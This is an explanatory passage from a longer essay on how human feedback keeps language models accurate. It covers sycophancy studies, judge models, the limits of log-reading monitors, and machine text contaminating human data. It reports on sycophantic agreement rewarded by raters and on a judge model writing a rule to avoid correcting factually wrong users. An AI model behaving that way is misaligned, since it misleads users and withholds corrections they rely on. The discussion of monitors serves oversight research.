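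Different kinds of human feedback conflicted before OpenAI released its GPT‑4o update. Users in small trials seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. The company's written principles discouraged sycophancy, but no test before the release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published a few days before that admission, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

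A single release doesn't show how common the problem is. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for a preference for agreement in three public collections of human choices. HH-RLHF comes from paid workers who chose the more helpful answer, Chatbot Arena from visitors to a site that compares models, and Community Alignment from people in five countries. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user. Its judgements about whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority judgement of human graders in 92% of 299 test cases.

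| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in Community Alignment. That is close to the 60% in the illustration, but agreeing with someone is often correct, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's visitors still leaned toward agreement by 23 percentage points, while the participants in Community Alignment leaned slightly against it. These results suggest that people don't always reward flattery, and that a developer can reduce the problem by changing whom it asks and how.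 Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these choices, so they couldn't measure how much sycophancy such training would cause.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable, while the fourth had no special instructions. The researchers first tested the versions on factual questions while a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated it from 1 to 5.

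| Instructions | Correct after pressure | Average satisfaction | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| None | 59.6% | 4.41 | 4.26 |

The strongly agreeable version was correct after pressure only 8.7% of the time, yet its ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly from those of the version without special instructions. All four versions scored between 53% and 55% on ordinary knowledge questions without pressure, so their knowledge was about the same and they differed in how often they kept correct answers under pressure.

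The participants discussed matters of opinion and never saw the factual errors from the other test, so their ratings don't show that people prefer false answers. Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that participants may have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than its disagreement. Still, training on these ratings would have moved the model away from the version that was most reliable under pressure.

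Giving a model more information about a user can make it more likely to agree with that user when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of an invented user, followed by a message in which that user invited unwarranted agreement. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else had little effect.

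A thumbs-up is good evidence that a user liked an answer. A developer can reasonably treat it as evidence about the river only if the user has some way to check the answer, such as going to look at the church steps.

### Models that judge by human principles

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also have models judge answers by principles that people wrote. In Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. It also compares pairs of answers by those principles, and the comparisons train a reward model. In the original version, the model's comparisons replaced human ratings of harmfulness, but people still rated helpfulness.

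The principles are therefore an indirect anchor. A few pages of human judgement affect a huge number of comparisons, but only through a model's reading of them. A principle such as preferring accurate advice about floods doesn't supply the facts needed to apply it, so a judge that relies on an outdated memory will still reward the answer that says the steps flood.

A judge can also misread the standard. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude Opus model write detailed grading rules from the names of desirable qualities. For "social harmony", the rules included an instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", which nobody had asked for. The researchers then trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using judges that followed such rules. For each of 20 qualities, one judge favored the quality and another favored its opposite.

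After 1,000 training steps, the models whose judges favored the qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the models whose judges favored the opposites. With a judge that favored no particular quality, the rate was 37.9%. The gap between the first two groups grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3 points at the end, so it might have widened further with more training.

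The effect is small, and the researchers had picked qualities that were likely to produce it. Twenty randomly chosen qualities shifted the results in both directions. Still, the experiment shows how a model can turn a reasonable human value into a reward for withholding corrections. People can at least read written rules. Anyone who reviewed the rule about social harmony could have removed it, but a similar bias in a million thumbs-up ratings is much harder to see.

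### Supplying information and authorizing goals

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) makes a more formal case for a permanent human role. It argues that human judgement is a structural requirement for autonomous AI systems that serve human purposes. It uses "anchor" to mean a point where such a system receives outside information or a standard that people have authorized. The argument involves both missing information and authority over goals, which people can provide.

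Li and colleagues prove that if any two situations leave identical records, but the system is still serving its goal in only one of them, a monitor that reads only those records will be wrong about one of the two. Suppose a program opens the mill's sluice when the river is high and logs each command. One night a worker swaps two cables, so the command now opens a different gate. If the program has no sensor on the gates, its log will look the same as before. A monitor that reads only the log must then give the same verdict before and after the swap, and one of those verdicts will be wrong. Adding more monitors that read the same log doesn't help.

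The proof is sound, but it applies only where such a pair of situations exists, which Li and colleagues say must be established for each system. It also gives people no special role. A person who had only the log could not tell the two situations apart any better than a program could, but a camera pointed at the sluice would show which one was real. In Li and colleagues' own example, the text of a scientific paper cannot show for certain that a work it cites exists, but a search of the literature can.

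Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always determine from a system's description whether the system will keep its goal forever. They imagine a system that simulates another program and changes its own goal if that program ever stops. Predicting whether the goal will change requires predicting whether the program stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that for every program.

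This theorem covers an unlimited future and a very broad class of systems. For any fixed number of steps, someone could simulate the systems in the proof and see what they do. The theorem also doesn't show that people can make predictions that algorithms can't. Li and colleagues note that the ability to make such predictions would itself be impossible to compute, and that claiming people have it would need a separate argument. The theorem supports checking systems while they run, whether people or machines do the checking.

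How often to check depends on reliability. If each step is correct with a probability of at least *p*, given that the earlier steps were correct, then *L* steps in a row are all correct with a probability of at least pᴸ. To keep this above a target τ, the number of steps between checks can be at most

L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

With *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, that allows 13 steps, and raising *p* to 0.99 allows 68. Better systems can therefore go longer between checks, and Li and colleagues accept that machines can do much of the checking once people have validated those machines. They also warn that human checks may not work well, citing an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

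The claim that people can't be eliminated depends instead on who has authority over a system's goals. Li and colleagues hold that the right to set or change those goals must remain traceable to people or institutions. They present this as a normative claim, about what should be the case, and neither proof establishes it. It is nearly true by definition for systems that serve human purposes, because a system that chose its own purposes wouldn't be one of them. Someone who thinks a wiser machine should choose our goals would reject the premise, and the mathematics doesn't refute that view.

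Li and colleagues cite a case that shows the difference between information and authority. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline didn't allow. Software could have looked up the airline's actual policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed. Better information would have prevented the mistake, but it would not have made the chatbot answerable for the airline's promises.

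The same division applies in the river town. Suppose the wall has a gate that can send floodwater either into the lower quarter or onto the farms. Gauges and maps can show how deep the water would be in each place, and a survey can show that 70% of residents would rather flood the farms. But the survey only shows what residents want. The council, or whoever else has the authority, must still decide whether to open the gate.

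The need for human authority supports a lasting role for people, but it doesn't show that a model loses touch with reality without them. A system could predict the water level in every street and still have no right to choose which street to flood. Human authority requires that people can learn what the system is doing and change its instructions when they want to. It doesn't require a constant stream of new text, since a council's decision can stand for years.

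### Feedback and the four ways of losing touch

Feedback matters to a model's understanding when it can restore something the model has lost or supply something it never had. None of the kinds of feedback below would give a model felt experience, so the last column covers only information about how things feel.

| Kind of feedback | Rare facts vanish | Words stop referring to things | Facts go out of date | Felt experience is missing |
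|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two answers | Help only if one answer still has the fact | Help if the rater knows what the name refers to | Help only if one answer is current | Show which description people prefer |
| Demonstrations | Can restore a lost fact | Can show how people who know the thing use its name | Current when written, if the writer is well informed | Can include a firsthand report |
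| Corrections with reasons | Can restore the fact and related ones | Can explain which thing has the name | Can say what changed and why | Can say what a description got wrong |
| Expert judgements backed by sources | Can restore the fact in a form others can check | Can connect a name to maps and records | As current as the sources | Depend on reports from the people affected |
| Traces of use | Weak, since few people need a rare fact | Can show what people now mean by a name | Can reveal a change quickly, but often not its cause | Give only indirect signs, such as avoiding a cold handrail |
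| Interviews and surveys | Can uncover facts that nobody wrote down | Can ask residents directly | Good for customs and opinions, if repeated | The most direct source of new reports |
| Decisions about purpose | Can require developers to preserve rare cases | Can settle an official name | Can require updates but don't supply them | Can require developers to ask the people affected |
| Models judging by human principles | Limited to what the judge knows or receives | Can repeat the judge's own confusions | Out of date unless the judge gets new information | Draw on what people have already reported |

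## Whether human feedback stays independent of machines

Human feedback can correct a model only if it adds information that did not come from models. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a town's church steps still flood, and pays a resident to choose between two answers. If the resident pastes both into a chatbot and submits its choice, the developer records a human judgement that contains only what the chatbot had learned. Machine output can enter supposedly human data in at least three ways: raters let a model do their work, people's own words and opinions change after they use models, and models write web pages that look human-written.

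### Raters who use a model

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (June 2023) made the first well-known estimate of AI use among crowd workers. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarize medical abstracts in about 100 words. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for an earlier study, then ran it on 46 new summaries. It flagged 21 of them (46%), or 15 (33%) at a stricter setting. Because the sample was small, the two 95% confidence intervals are wide, together running from 20% to 61%. The task was also tedious for a person and easy for ChatGPT, so it probably attracted more AI use than most.

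The newest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), observed AI use more directly. It matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 participants on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, with records of 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly. ChatGPT had helped with 1.00% of the submissions (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%), with no detectable rise over time. Although 68% of the participants had used it for a study at least once, 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

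A language model classified which chats had helped with a submission. On a sample of 100 submissions, its labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators, with a kappa of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The 1% figure may be too low, because about three quarters of the participants also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers didn't collect. It may also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because every participant used ChatGPT weekly. More than half of the assisted submissions included AI-supplied answers about attitudes, preferences or other personal matters, although those questions were meant to collect the participant's own views.

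How often participants use AI to answer seems to depend heavily on the platform. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people on each. They suspected AI use by under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, judging mainly by what people pasted and typed, but they couldn't confirm who had used it. Raters under contract to an AI developer may behave differently, so these rates can't be assumed to apply to them.

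### What shared mistakes do to a panel

Developers collect many ratings because different people's mistakes tend to cancel out, but mistakes that raters share don't cancel. Suppose *n* equally accurate raters each estimate the river's height, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. If one rater's error has a variance of σ², the error of their average has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

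The average of *k* independent raters would have a variance of σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent raters the panel is worth:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 raters and an illustrative correlation of 0.2, *k* is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. Adding 900 raters would raise it only to 5.0, because *k* can't exceed 1/ρ. With 25 raters and a correlation of 0.05, *k* is about 11. A developer in this position would do better to find raters who rely on different sources than to hire more of the same kind.

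Copying from one chatbot creates such a correlation. If each rater copies the same model's answer with probability *a* and otherwise makes independent errors, two raters both copy with probability *a*², and ρ equals *a*². The table applies this to the shares that Veselovsky and Sehgal's teams measured, with 10% added for comparison. (This is our own arithmetic. It assumes that the model's errors are as large as a person's and equally likely to go either way.)

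| Share of ratings copied | What 100 raters are worth | What 10,000 raters are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 50 | 99 |
| 33% | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| 46% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

A copying rate of 1% hardly affects a small panel, but it halves the value of a very large one. At the 2023 rates, adding raters gains almost nothing. People also share mistakes for reasons unrelated to AI, such as having read the same old guidebook, so real panels are worth less than the table suggests.

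### Words and opinions that people pick up

A rater who writes without AI help may still have learned some of her habits from a chatbot. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched 737,083 hours of podcast conversation for words that ChatGPT favors. They chose unscripted speech because speakers can't paste chatbot text into it. A classifier identified the unscripted episodes with about 90% accuracy, so some scripted ones probably remain.

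The researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate how often people would have used a word without ChatGPT, combining other words whose use had followed a similar trend before its release. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). It later fell to 15% below the estimate. The decline began around the time that OpenAI made a newer model free and people started to recognize "delve" as a sign of AI writing. Use of other favored words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", remained elevated.

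An experiment by the same team found that a short conversation with a chatbot can influence which words people use afterward. The 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The experiment didn't test whether the effect lasted for days or weeks.

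Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) found a weaker pattern in later work on speech. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* compared 22.1 million words of conversational podcasts from before and after 2022. Of 20 words that models overuse, 14 became more common and 6 less common, and the overall rise was moderate but statistically significant. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, a change that could be due to chance. Synonyms of the 20 words showed no clear trend. Anderson and colleagues had no estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT, and they leave the cause open. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that AI-favored words became more common in written news while matched ordinary words did not, but a model may have written some of that text.

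The overuse may itself have started with human feedback. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites research that traces it to training on human preferences. If so, a model learned the tastes of a fairly small group of raters, and those tastes then spread from the model into the speech of people who had never rated anything. Some of those people may become raters.

This matters little for facts about the river, since a resident who says "delve" knows as well as anyone whether her kitchen flooded. But it can change facts about language. If enough residents learn from a chatbot to call the newer bridge "the Widow", that becomes the bridge's name. A model trained on their speech would then be right about the name, even though a machine's mistake started the change, and the town would have lost the independent usage that could have revealed the mistake.

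AI writing assistants can also shift people's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set to favor one side. Their posts leaned toward that side, and so did their answers to a survey right afterwards. A developer who then asked these people for their views would collect some of the assistant's slant, and nothing in the data would reveal it.

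### Web pages that a model wrote

The web is the largest store of human writing, and models now write part of it. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the Open Pangram detection model to check 10,000 English-language pages from a July 2026 crawl, and found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of them. The share was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those may not be typical. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled websites from the Internet Archive. According to its abstract, which Marginal Revolution (2026) reprinted, a detector classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. More AI text was associated with less variety in meaning, but the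 study found no significant evidence that it made the web less accurate.

These numbers depend on the detectors' accuracy. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and nearly all of those must be false alarms. A commercial detector from the same company agreed with it on 96% of pages, but because humans wrote most pages, the two would have agreed on about 90% by chance (our calculation from the reported kappa of 0.61).

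Detectors also miss machine text. If a detector flags a share *f* of all pages, a share *e* of human pages and a share *s* of machine pages, the true share of machine pages is

(f − e) / (s − e)

On one English benchmark, Open Pangram detected 72% of machine-written texts. If it performed equally well on Pew's pages, the true share of machine-written pages would be (0.10 − 0.01)/(0.72 − 0.01), or about 13%.

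Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used a more elaborate correction of this kind on 5.1 million pages in many languages. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%), and that 33% of English-only pages did. The English figure is far above Pew's, although both teams used Open Pangram on pages from the same archive, Common Crawl. One likely reason is that Visokay and colleagues probably used a looser cut-off for labelling a page machine-written, since theirs flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. They also left out very short pages. The gap between the studies reflects the uncertainty better than the narrow interval does, and the share of English pages with AI text could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

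Visokay and colleagues considered adding the commercial Pangram detector to their estimate, but it tended to miss the same machine texts as Open Pangram. In a test, it missed 36% of the machine texts that Open Pangram missed and only 4% of those that Open Pangram caught. The correlation between their misses was 0.43, so by the formula for raters the two detectors are worth about 1.4 independent ones. The researchers left the commercial detector out and used one that works on a different principle.

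### What the remedies preserve and cost

An archive from before 2022 contains almost no text by modern language models, so developers can use it to prevent collapse. They can also use it to calibrate detectors, as Visokay and colleagues did when they counted false alarms on old pages. However, the archive goes out of date.

Records of where data came from let developers add new material. A developer who knows that a letter came from a resident last March, and whether she used a chatbot, can decide how much weight to give it. But someone has to make the record when the data is created, and contributors may lie. Xu and Malkin recommend logging keystrokes, which shows when a participant pastes in a long answer all at once. Logging reduces participants' privacy, and they could still retype an answer from a phone.

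Records covering many tasks would help more than checks on single answers. Removing the 21 heaviest users of AI from Sehgal and colleagues' data would have lowered the share of assisted submissions from 1.00% to 0.40%, but a platform would have to identify such people in advance. They currently have little reason to stop. Researchers paid for all 60 assisted submissions to studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI.

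Asking people not to use AI is free, and Xu and Malkin found no signs of AI use among 50 Prolific participants they had asked to avoid it. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well because answer quality fell.

Detectors can help filter machine-written text out of data whose origin nobody recorded. Suppose 330 of 1,000 English pages are machine-written, and a detector finds 72% of those while wrongly flagging 4.5% of the human ones. Discarding every flagged page removes about 238 machine pages and 30 human ones. About 13% of the remaining 732 pages are still machine-written. On pages that mix English with another language, the false alarm rate in Visokay and colleagues' old crawls was 28.5%, so the same filter would discard more than a quarter of the human writing on such pages.

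*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes screening whole collections of text, instead of single pages, for machine-written material. It measures the variety of words, the frequency of rare phrases and how much several small models disagree about how predictable the text is, then compares the results with those for older human text. A simple cut-off produced four times as many false alarms as intended, but better calibration largely fixed this. In a small test, contamination didn't measurably harm a model's accuracy, so the study couldn't show that removing it helps. Removing more text than was contaminated risked doing harm.

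A researcher can also sit in the room while people answer. This prevents copying, but it is slow and expensive, and people may act differently there. In a pilot with 88 student volunteers, Xu and Malkin didn't see some habits common online, such as browsing other websites during a survey. Supervision also can't undo what people have already picked up, so someone who learned "mug" from a chatbot yesterday may still say it with a researcher watching.

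Direct measurement avoids that problem because a chatbot can't change a river gauge's reading. But it covers only what people have built instruments to record, and logs of human activity, such as taxi journeys, may already reflect a model's advice.

### What people still contribute when they use AI

Visokay and colleagues' 24% figure includes pages that a model only edited, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the web has lost its human source. If a resident sees a flood reach the church steps and has a chatbot tidy up her letter about it, a detector might flag the letter even though it still draws on what she saw.

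Many raters who use AI also do part of the work themselves. In 40% of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, the participant exchanged only one message with ChatGPT. In the others, the messages typically spanned 29% of the study. The participants may have thought about the remaining questions on their own, though it's impossible to tell from the chat histories how carefully.

*Notes on a World with Generative AI* (Askitas, 2025) is an example of such mixed work. The economist Nikos Askitas says he developed the essay in exchanges with a language model, starting from his own ideas. He warns that replacing human workers can erode the original material that models depend on. If he is right, the greater danger is that fewer people will be paid to find things out and write them down, and no method of sorting human text from machine text can prevent that.

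People also live with the consequences of what models tell them, and this corrects some errors better than others. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells the organizers of a town fair that the lower meadow is dry in spring. They will find their stalls in water and complain. But if it wrongly says that the church steps flood, the organizers will put the stalls elsewhere, and their plans will look like evidence that the steps aren't safe. That error can last until someone who lives nearby sees that the steps are dry at high water and says so.
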